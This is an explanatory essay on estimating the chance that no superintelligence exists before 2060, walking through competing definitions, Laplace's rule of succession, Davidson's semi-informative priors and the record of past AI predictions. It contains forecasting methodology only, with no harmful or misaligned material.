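# Forecasting when superintelligence will be built, and whether it could still be missing in 2060

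## The event, the date and the condition

A superintelligence (ASI) would be an AI system far better than the best humans, or than large groups of experts, at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody has built one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is a lower bar because it only has to match human professionals across most cognitive work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that many of the largest AI organisations now treat AGI as a goal for the coming decade. The question is how likely it is that no superintelligence will exist before 1 January 2060, assuming people keep trying to build smarter AI.

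Small changes in the wording of that question can move the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for when all human occupations would become fully automatable. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart and fall on either side of 2060. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) read the question about occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain part of the gap. They add that even under a single definition, a change of framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats such effects as a sign that most experts have given the subject little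 thought, in the commentary to its quantitative *AI Futures Model* (2025).

### Four thresholds for superintelligence

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with people. His later book *Superintelligence*, quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions exclude a chess program. Neither specifies how much smarter than humans the intellect must be, so two people can accept the same definition and still disagree about whether a given machine meets it.

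In 1998, Bostrom measured superintelligence against the individual human brain. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do worse than a single person in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with the kind of collective that Bostrom left out. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology and textbooks of 2010 because people with better tools can do more, so a standard of "whatever humans can do" would keep rising. In the limit, humans could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem. The DeepMind team also considered a stricter standard, under which a system counts only once help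 from a large group of humans no longer improves its results, but decided against it.

Whether a definition requires a single intellect or allows a collective matters for one plausible route to superintelligence. Suppose a company runs ten million copies of a human-level AI that pool what they learn. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, so the copies count if their joint work is good enough. On Bostrom's 1998 definition they count only if together they amount to one intellect, which is arguable because he allowed for an ensemble of networked computers.

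The AI Futures Project tried to define ASI numerically. Its ASI exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The gap is measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread on a bell curve. If the best person in a profession is one in a million, that person is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, and the ASI must be three times as far above it, at about 14.3. On a bell curve, that corresponds to roughly one person in 10⁴⁶. The definition is precise, but nobody could carry out the measurement, because no profession is that large. The forecasters instead imagine sampling its members from parallel Earths.

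Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, instead defines superintelligence by results, as an AI that could produce a century's worth of technology in one year if it had its own labs and factories. This may be the hardest of the four definitions to meet, because it depends on more than thinking. Alexander suggests that each level of technology may need many people tinkering with the previous one before the next insights appear. If that takes longer than a year, an AI could not meet his definition, however intelligent it was.

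His forecasts depend heavily on the threshold. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His median time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is four years, and his median time from AGI to the century-in-a-year machine is ten. He gives a 75% chance that the first arrives within ten years of AGI and the second within 50. If AGI arrives in 2034, his median date, those 75% marks fall in 2044 and 2084, on either side of 2060.

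The stricter the definition of superintelligence, the more likely, or at least as likely, it is that none will have been built by a given date. A probability of "no superintelligence" therefore means little unless the forecaster states the definition.

### Why human-level AI sets a floor

Any system far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task also matches professionals at most of them. A world with a superintelligence is therefore a world with human-level AI, and the chance of having no superintelligence cannot fall below the chance of having no human-level AI:

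P(no ASI before 2060) = P(no AGI before 2060) + P(AGI but no ASI before 2060)

If a forecaster puts the chance of no AGI by 2060 at 10%, and the chance of AGI but no superintelligence by then at 15%, their chance of no superintelligence by 2060 must be 25%. This total cannot be lower than the chance of no AGI, so a forecaster who gives 20% to no AGI cannot give 5% to no superintelligence.

The rule works only if AGI is defined in terms of cognitive work. A superintelligence could be running in a data centre before anyone has automated plumbing, so the survey's estimate of 2116 for automating all occupations doesn't set an earliest date for superintelligence.

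Definitions of AGI also require different levels of capability. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of them already. The AI Futures Project prefers a milestone it calls TED-AI (top-human-expert-dominating AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the project's model, a TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. Forecasters who agree about everything else should expect a shorter wait for superintelligence if they measure it from TED-AI rather than from median human performance.

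### The date

The deadline is the first moment of 2060. That leaves 33 full years, 2027 through 2059, plus the last weeks of 2026, which are too few to matter. Some people take "by 2060" to mean the end of that year, but at a 3% chance of success per year, the extra year changes the forecast by only about one percentage point.

The system must exist before the deadline. A superintelligence running in a laboratory in December 2059 would count even if the world didn't find out until 2061.

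### Continued effort, and three ways to have no superintelligence

The condition is that well-funded attempts to build more capable AI continue, without a lasting ban, a voluntary halt or a civilisational disaster. Chalmers (2010) set a similar condition in *The Singularity*. He argued that AI would reach human level, then pass the most intelligent human, then go as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, and he listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

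Chalmers avoided defining a defeater as anything that prevents superintelligence, because that would have made his conclusion nearly trivial. A forecast conditional on "continued effort" would have the same problem if the phrase meant "effort that continued until it succeeded", because the chance of failure would then be zero by definition.

Continued effort does not guarantee success by a given date, either. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom saw two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even work continued indefinitely never reaches it, or people might never develop the one technology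 that would provide it, though research continues elsewhere. The conjecture also sets no deadline, so it could be true even if superintelligence did not arrive until 2200.

Some cases are borderline. Chalmers admitted that resource limits might count either as circumstances that block a capacity or as proof that the capacity never existed. Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that investment and improvement will continue, but they still consider another "AI winter", a long period of reduced research, plausible. A technical plateau, tighter credit or regulation could each cause one. It seems best to classify these cases by cause. If funding falls because results stopped improving, or because each improvement came to cost more than it earned, then the problem was too hard to solve in the time available and the outcome counts as "not reached". A treaty that forbids large training runs for 20 years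 breaks the condition, but a pause of a few months does not.

Sorting every possible history up to 2060 in this way gives three branches. Effort continues throughout (call this C), or a lasting ban or voluntary halt begins (B), or a civilisational disaster strikes (D). Where a history contains both a ban and a disaster, the earlier one decides the label. The total is then

P(no ASI) = P(C) × P(no ASI | C) + P(B) × P(no ASI | B) + P(D) × P(no ASI | D)

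The upright bar means "given that", and it marks a conditional probability, which is the chance of one thing assuming another is true. In an example with invented numbers, there is an 85% chance that effort continues, a 10% chance of a ban or halt, and a 5% chance of a disaster. The chance of no superintelligence is 20% if effort continues, 70% after a ban or halt, and 80% after a disaster. Multiplying the two probabilities for each case and adding the results gives a total chance of no superintelligence of 17% + 7% + 4% = 28%.

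The 20% is the probability that superintelligence will still be missing in 2060 if efforts to build it continue, and the 28% is the probability that it will be missing for any reason. People often quote one when they mean the other. The 70% and 80% are below 100% because superintelligence might be built before the ban or the war, or a ban might lapse early enough for it to be built by 2060.

### Medians, tails and yearly chances

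A forecaster's median date is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The tail is the probability they give to late dates or to "never". The tail matters more for a question about 2060, and readers can infer little about it from the median.

The easiest way to see this is through the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. To get the chance of reaching 2060 without a superintelligence, multiply together the chances of getting through each year without one. With a constant hazard h that comes to (1 − h)³³:

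| Constant hazard per year | Chance of no superintelligence before 2060 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 51% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 3% |

Two forecasters might both put the hazard at 10% a year until the end of 2036. One keeps it at 10% after that. The other drops it to 1%, thinking that if the current approach has not worked after ten years, it probably lacks something basic. Both have a median in 2033, but the first gives a 3% chance of no superintelligence before 2060 and the second gives 28%.

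Real forecasts can combine an early median with a long tail. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave mid-2032 as his median for the full automation of coding, a milestone well short of superintelligence in the project's model. His 90th percentile, the date by which he was 90% sure it would have happened, was 2085. The model's was 2062. He had already lengthened his forecast, partly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes, before he moved the 90th percentile out to 2085. Although he expected automated coding within seven years, he left a more than 10% chance that it would still be missing in 2060, in which case superintelligence would be missing too.

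Forecasts of AI also use two measures of input. Compute is the number of single arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train or run a system. Effective compute multiplies that number by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method needs a third of the calculation for the same result, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude. They stress that the estimates are uncertain, and errors in the three factors compound when multiplied.

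### How anyone would know

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. First, a capability exists. Later, companies build it into widely used products, and later still it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

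The forecast is about when the capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Its effects on the wider world could come much later. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. On that pattern, a superintelligence first switched on in 2045 might barely show in the economic statistics of 2060. The pattern may not hold for software, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and a capable enough AI could help with its own adoption. Even so, Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, expects AI to surpass the top geniuses before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. An ordinary-looking job market in 2059 would therefore be only weak evidence that no superintelligence existed. The persistence of ageing or disease would not settle the question either, because a superintelligence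 as Genewein and colleagues define it is not omnipotent.

A direct test of superintelligence is impractical because it would require assembling tens of thousands of experts, taking away every tool invented since 2010 and waiting ten years for a comparison. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems for AI, mostly measure narrow tasks. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the top systems all score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. The case that a system is superintelligent would probably rest on its record of work. It would need to have solved new problems in many unrelated fields that had defeated the strongest human teams, and to do no worse than people in any large area. The last requirement could be the main obstacle, since progress has been uneven so far and people could disagree about whether a machine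 that proves deep theorems but fails at something simple meets the standard of "virtually every task".

A forecaster can handle borderline cases by imagining a panel of well-informed judges in 2070, with full access to the laboratories' records, deciding whether any system that existed on 31 December 2059 met the stated threshold. If the judges would split evenly over a system built in 2058, the forecaster should count that scenario as half a yes and half a no.

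## Estimating from the years without success

Someone who knew only how long people had been trying to build AI could still estimate the chance of success by 2060. Forecasters call this estimate a prior, the probability they assign before looking at more specific evidence. This prior ignores what AI systems can now do, so it makes a poor final answer, but forecasters can use it to judge how strong the other evidence must be to justify a confident forecast.

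The method suits AGI better than superintelligence, because AI researchers have pursued AGI since the field began. Its estimate of the chance of no AGI by a given date is still a lower bound on the chance of no superintelligence by then.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He believed the Earth was 5,000 years old, which meant 1,826,213 sunrises, and calculated a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun would not rise tomorrow, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts. The same reasoning applies to a run of failures.

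Suppose each year of AI research has the same chance p of producing AGI, and nobody knows what p is. Laplace's approach treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset. For a known p, the chance of m failures in a row is (1 − p)ᵐ. Averaging that over all the possible values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵐ dp = 1/(m + 1)

The chance of m + n failures in a row is likewise 1/(m + n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of n more failures, given that m have already happened:

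P(n more failures | m failures) = (m + 1)/(m + n + 1)

Most accounts date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If we count 2026 as complete, 70 years have passed without AGI and 33 remain before 2060. The chance of no AGI before 2060 is then 71/104, or about 68%.

The hazard rate in this calculation falls from 1/72 (about 1.4%) in 2027 to just under 1% by 2059, because each year without success is a little more evidence that the problem is hard.

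The problem is the starting assumption that every value of p is equally likely. The average is then one half, so the people at Dartmouth should have given themselves an even chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the uniform prior more generally. The prior treats a probability between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed and hardly any have a success rate in the second range.

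Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on whether a trial is a month, a year or a decade. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, removed this problem by letting the length of a trial shrink towards zero. After T years with no success, the chance of t more years without one becomes 1/(1 + t/T). For AI that is 70/103, which is still 68%. The estimate barely changes because trial length matters very little after 70 trials, though it matters a lot after one or two.

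Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version of Laplace's rule is as optimistic as the original, and performs worst when success is expected to take a long time and the record is still short. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet. But anyone starting an ambitious research project has other reasons to doubt that it will succeed quickly, as did the people who began AI research in 1956.

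### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson tried to include those other reasons in the calculation in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned only two things each year: how much time, labour and computing had gone into AI, and whether AGI existed yet.

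His method keeps Laplace's assumption that the chance of success per trial is unknown but constant, and lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The first is the start date, before which failure is weak evidence. The second is the definition of a trial. The third is the first-trial probability, which Laplace's rule fixes at one half. The fourth is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate.

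The name comes from a way of reading Laplace's formula. It gives the same answers as simply counting successes and failures, provided that the forecaster pretends to have seen one success and one failure before the start. A forecaster who thinks AGI is harder can pretend to have seen one success and 299 failures, which makes the first-trial probability 1/300. In general, with a first-trial probability of 1/N and v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after m failures is

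1/(N + m/v)

If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century passes without success, assuming one virtual success lowers the estimate to 1/200. Assuming ten lowers it only to 1/110, which suits someone who was already very sure how hard the problem was, and assuming a tenth of one lowers it to 1/1,100. Davidson found the drop to 1/200 the most reasonable of the three and preferred to assume between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

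These choices produce a beta-geometric distribution over the number of trials needed. The "geometric" part describes how long a run of failures lasts when the chance per trial is known, and the "beta" part describes the uncertainty about that chance. With one virtual success, the chance that the first success comes on trial k is

P(k) = (N − 1)/[(N + k − 2)(N + k − 1)]

Adding these up gives a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. With N = 300, there is still a 20% chance of no AGI after 1,200 years of effort.

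For the question about 2060, the formula becomes

P(n more failures | m failures) = (N − 1 + m)/(N − 1 + m + n)

Setting N = 2 recovers Laplace's rule. Davidson's central value of N = 300 gives 369/402, or about 92% for no AGI before 2060.

That 92% comes almost entirely from the first-trial probability, and very little of it comes from the 70 years of failure. If the 33 years to 2060 were the first 33 years of AI research, the same inputs would give 90%. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries already expected it not to arrive in the first seven decades, so they learn almost nothing from its absence. The failure of attempts since the 1950s is therefore a weak argument for a late date.

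### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson looked for reference classes, groups of past cases similar enough to AGI to suggest how long it might take. He thought the most informative class was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies a first-trial probability of about 1/76 and an 81% chance of no AGI before 2060.

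The list contains only successes, though, so it leaves out unfinished projects such as fusion power. Physicists have worked on controlled fusion for about as long as computer scientists have worked on AI, and there is still no commercial fusion power station. If each of the 11 successes were matched by another project that had already gone more than 75 years without succeeding, only about a quarter of the whole group would have succeeded within 75 years. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 20% over the same period, which is a somewhat larger correction.

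Technologies that transformed work and society are a much smaller class. Davidson assumed there had been two such transformations, for which the usual candidates are agriculture and industry. Two in roughly 10,000 years would suggest a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per year, but far more technological progress happens in a modern year than in an ancient one. He therefore made the yearly chance proportional to the amount of progress, which raised it to about 1 in 130. He treated this as an upper limit, since AGI can be no more likely than a transformative technology of any kind. Two cases are very few to estimate a rate from, and someone who thinks AGI would matter more than industrialisation did could say there are no comparable cases.

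Mathematical conjectures offer better data but a looser analogy. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked at notable conjectures not chosen for their difficulty and found that an open one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson considered this the least informative of his reference classes because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

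Putting each of these numbers into the formula, with calendar years as trials and a 1956 start, gives the following:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI before 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a scientific field, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 78% |
| The same, conservative reading | 1/300 | 92% |
| The same, lowest defensible value | 1/3,000 | 99% |
| Transformative technologies | at most 1/130 | at least 86% |
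| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 88% |

A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced Davidson's work, noted that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If each had a high yearly chance of success, we should expect frequent technological revolutions. Davidson had anticipated this objection. He supposed that scientific fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that fewer than one would succeed every 20 years. He concluded that the first-trial probability should be below 1/100, though he gave little weight to the exact number.

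His preferred range was 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 97% to 84% chance of no AGI before 2060. He chose 1/300 from that range by judgement and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

### Counting research and computing instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2025. Davidson's alternative counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as one trial. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

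The justification comes from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the level of technology, A, improves at the rate δLAᵠ. Here L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much earlier progress helps or hinders later work. If φ is below 1, as the historical record suggests, A ends up proportional to a power of the total research done. Each 1% increase in total research then improves technology by a fixed percentage. Davidson also assumed that each such improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

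To connect this with the calendar-year estimate, he assumed that 1/300 per year was right for a field growing at a typical rate, which he took to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. AI grew faster, at about 11% a year judging by published papers. Since ln(1.11)/ln(1.043) is about 2.5, each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 typical years. The 70 years since 1956 become 174, and the 33 years to 2060 become 82 if growth continues at this pace. The chance of no AGI before 2060 falls from 92% to about 85%, or (299 + 174)/(299 + 174 + 82).

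Faster growth lowers the figure further, to about 80% at 21% a year. However high the growth rate, the figure cannot fall below Laplace's 68%, because steady growth adds past failures as well as future trials. It can fall below 68% only if inputs grow faster in the future than they did before, or if the earlier failures count for less.

A trial can instead be defined as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to build an AI system. Davidson assumed that one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of compute. He based this on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings, while total AI research roughly doubled. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute counts as about 11 typical years.

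He started the count with the amount of computing that one dollar bought in 1956. The largest training run grew by almost 18 orders of magnitude from that point to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If it grew another three orders of magnitude by the end of 2026, the past counts as 226 typical years of failure. The table below uses two possible values for how much compute will grow by 2060.

| What counts as a trial | Growth assumed up to 2060 | Chance of no AGI before 2060 |
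|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | none needed | 92% |
| Research, from 1956 | 11% a year | 85% |
| Compute, from 1956 | 5 orders of magnitude | 91% |
| Compute, from 1956 | 10 orders of magnitude | 83% |
| Compute, from 10²¹ FLOP | 5 orders of magnitude | 84% |
| Compute, from 10²¹ FLOP | 10 orders of magnitude | 72% |

The last two rows use a later start date. Davidson considered the idea that AGI was impossible until developers could afford to run something with the brain's computing power for two weeks of testing, which he put at about 10²¹ FLOP. On that assumption, earlier failures are not evidence about when AGI will arrive. He gave AGI a 50% chance by the time a project used 10⁴¹ FLOP, a rough estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution. He did not literally believe either number. The rows mainly show that the figure drops when decades of failure no longer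 count and many more trials are still to come.

### Davidson's own ranges

Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 depended on what he counted as a trial. Calendar years gave a range of 1% to 9%, with a central estimate of 4%. Researcher-years gave 2% to 15%, with a central estimate of 8%, and compute gave 2% to 22%, with a central estimate of 15%. Starting the count as late as 2000 and assuming a high first-trial probability raised the upper ends of these ranges to between 12% and 28%.

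He then averaged over the different versions. He weighted each by its plausibility, then reduced that weight more if the version had implied a higher probability of AGI by 2020. He also reserved some weight for AGI being impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
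| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary by a research group that tracks AI trends, gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2050 on the central settings. A straight line from there to 20% in 2100 passes through about 13% in 2060, so the chance of no AGI by then is about 87%. That estimate starts from 2020. Updating it for the absence of AGI through 2025 raises the chance of no AGI by 2060 to about 90%.

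The effect of giving some initial weight to impossibility depends on the first-trial probability. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes the biologist's variant of Laplace's rule, which gives half the initial weight to the hypothesis that a pattern never breaks. Applied to AI, with Laplace's prior for the other half, it puts the chance of no AGI before 2060 above 99%. The figure is so high because Laplace's prior starts with an implausibly high chance of early success, which makes 70 years of failure count as strong evidence for impossibility. With Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300, an initial 20% weight on impossibility had grown only to 23% by 2020. With 1/10 it would have grown to 67%, which he took as a reason to reject such high values.

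### Objections to the method

In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, another LessWrong discussion, one contributor objects that years of research are not independent attempts, because technology improves and later attempts should be more likely to succeed. AGI was close to impossible in 1957, yet the basic model makes that the most likely year. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements. The yearly chance then starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly declines. When he kept the chance of success in the first century the same, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100.

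The change is small because the model treats the number of remaining achievements as unknown. Assuming a specific number can give a very different answer. Suppose three independent breakthroughs are still missing, people have sought each since 1956, and Laplace's rule applies to each. Each then has about a 32% chance of arriving before 2060, so the chance of getting all three is about 0.32³, or 3%. Independence is doubtful, however, because one advance in learning algorithms could deliver several of them.

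One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* on LessWrong called the framework "useless", arguing that a "first trial" of AGI isn't clear-cut and has no sensible probability. Nobody can observe a first-trial probability, but forecasters can restate it as a claim that people have opinions about. A value of 1/300 means a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years of serious effort, and anyone who finds that too low or too high can adjust it.

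The 1956 start date looks arbitrary too, because people have wanted to automate their work for thousands of years. But counting every year since 5000 BC equally would treat a Bronze Age year as a year of AI research, which would make AGI seem very unlikely. When Davidson weighted years by technological progress, everything before 1956 came to about 139 modern years. Adding those to the 1/300 calculation raises the chance of no AGI before 2060 from 92% to 94%, and starting in 2000 lowers it to 91%. The start date matters much more for someone who begins with a high first-trial probability, because each year of failure lowers a high probability more.

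Choosing the reference class is harder to defend. AGI resembles a scientific goal, a transformative invention and an unsolved problem, and there is no rule for how much each resemblance should count. Using several classes reduces the dependence on any one, but the same person still picks them all. Davidson suggested checking how well the method would have predicted the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important. He did not run this test, so the method's calibration is unknown.

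Another problem is that Davidson's estimate is for AGI, not superintelligence. His AGI can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human's cost. That standard is well above the median professional but still short of superintelligence. He conceded that his judgements might not respond to small changes in the milestone, and that the record of scientific fields reaching their goals is weaker evidence about superintelligent AI than about AGI. Applying the same formula directly to superintelligence would be a mistake, because the 70 years of failure would mean something different for a machine that depends on another machine nobody has built. It is cleaner to estimate the date of AGI first and then add the wait from AGI to superintelligence.

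Davidson's figures are already conditional on continued effort, because he defined a calendar-year trial as a year of sustained AI research. A year under a worldwide ban wouldn't count.

### How much weight the prior should keep

Davidson offered the prior as a starting point, to be updated on everything it leaves out. He compared it to forecasting the next iPhone's release from base rates, which would be pointless once Apple had announced the date. In 2021 he thought the state of AI was a reason to lower the odds of AGI in the next few years, since no system could run a company or carry out scientific research. Expert surveys gave higher chances than his for the coming decades, which was a reason to raise them. AI has improved a great deal since then, so its limitations are now a weaker reason to doubt that AGI will arrive soon.

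One way to include such evidence is to multiply odds. The researcher-year estimate gives a 15% chance of AGI before 2060, or odds of 15:85. The multiplier is how much likelier today's AI systems would be in a world where AGI arrives before 2060 than in one where it doesn't. If they would be ten times likelier, the odds become 150:85 and the chance of AGI rises to 64%. If they would be 50 times likelier, the chance rises to 90%. The chance of no AGI before 2060 can therefore fall from 85% to 10% without anyone having made an error, but only if the evidence is that strong.

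The prior is also useful to a forecaster who trusts the direct evidence, even if only as a check. Sarma and colleagues observe that models built from technical trends may share errors, and that base rates from the wider history of technology offer a check on them. A forecaster can allow for this by including the prior in the final average, with a weight equal to the chance that the direct methods are all badly wrong in the same way. Suppose those methods give a 15% chance of no AGI before 2060 and the prior gives 85%. A weight of 10% on the prior raises the combined estimate to 22%, and a weight of 20% raises it to 29%.

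A weight in that range seems right. A much higher weight would make a guess about 1956 count for more than decades of observing the technology itself. A weight of zero would require near-certainty that today's trends lead to AGI, and the trends alone do not justify that certainty.

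## How past predictions about AI have turned out

How far to trust a forecast based on today's evidence depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts were. Forecasters seem to have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Well-known predictions of human-level AI gave dates that were too early, while many recent predictions of scores on AI tests were too low. Someone forecasting to 2060 has to decide whether either kind of error is a reason to change the estimate, and in which direction.

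### Dates that have passed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The same year the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. He meant a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, so his is one of the few predictions of superintelligence itself whose date has passed. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on when computers would match the number of operations per second in a human brain. According to the AI Futures Project, he predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

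Simon allowed 20 years and 61 have passed, so he was wrong by a factor of at least three. Good and Moravec were each wrong by a factor of at least 1.7. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, eight years away, and if that wait turned out to be three times as long, AGI would arrive in 2050. His median wait from AGI to AI smarter than the top geniuses is another four years. That makes 12 years in total, and tripling it would move the date to 2062.

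It would be a mistake to apply that correction mechanically, though, because the record so far can only contain errors in one direction. AGI doesn't exist, so every prediction that it would exist by now was too early, and no prediction can turn out to be too late until AGI arrives. This would be true even if forecasters were unbiased, as likely to be late as early.

Treating failed predictions as evidence also risks counting the same evidence twice. The base rate from 70 years of AI research already includes the fact that no AGI existed in 1985 or 2010, and Simon's failed prediction only repeats that fact. Failed predictions can add evidence only if we learn something from them about the predictors, such as whether experts knew more than anyone else or whether people tend to pick a convenient date.

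### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns of this kind in a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the median expert's date if the source was a survey. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence, or for something short of human level, he used that date unadjusted.

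Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the predictions. They had expected this because research on expert judgement finds that people do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and nobody gets feedback on the date of AGI.

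They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those placed AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's estimated death, so they rejected the theory.

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public dataset had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as a possible answer, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken it for a list of experts. Good, Moravec and three others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field:

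| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. People who work on AGI expect it soonest. They may know more than the others, or people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. The table isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

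The clustering survived in a weaker form, with every group except "others" still choosing 10 to 25 years more often than other ranges. Repeatedly predicting that AGI is about 20 years away can be honest, even though it looks like a way to avoid being checked. A forecaster who believes AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year should give a median 20 years away, and should give the same answer every year until it arrives. The long wait is evidence against that belief, since a 3.4% yearly chance from 1956 onwards would have left only a 9% chance of reaching 2026 without AGI.

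AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey summaries and some repeated predictions by the same person from the collection, leaving 65 predictions. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI was only 0.13, so later predictors put AI about as far ahead as earlier ones did. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so this is weak evidence that predictors ignored what was happening in the field. The six predictions made before 1980 all gave a shorter time until AI than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

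Those six people were a poor guide to what their colleagues believed. Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people in the 1970s, and most of the computer scientists among them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes the same contrast between the optimistic public statements and Michie's survey. People remember Simon because he was bold and wrong, and have mostly forgotten the respondents who correctly answered "more than 50 years."

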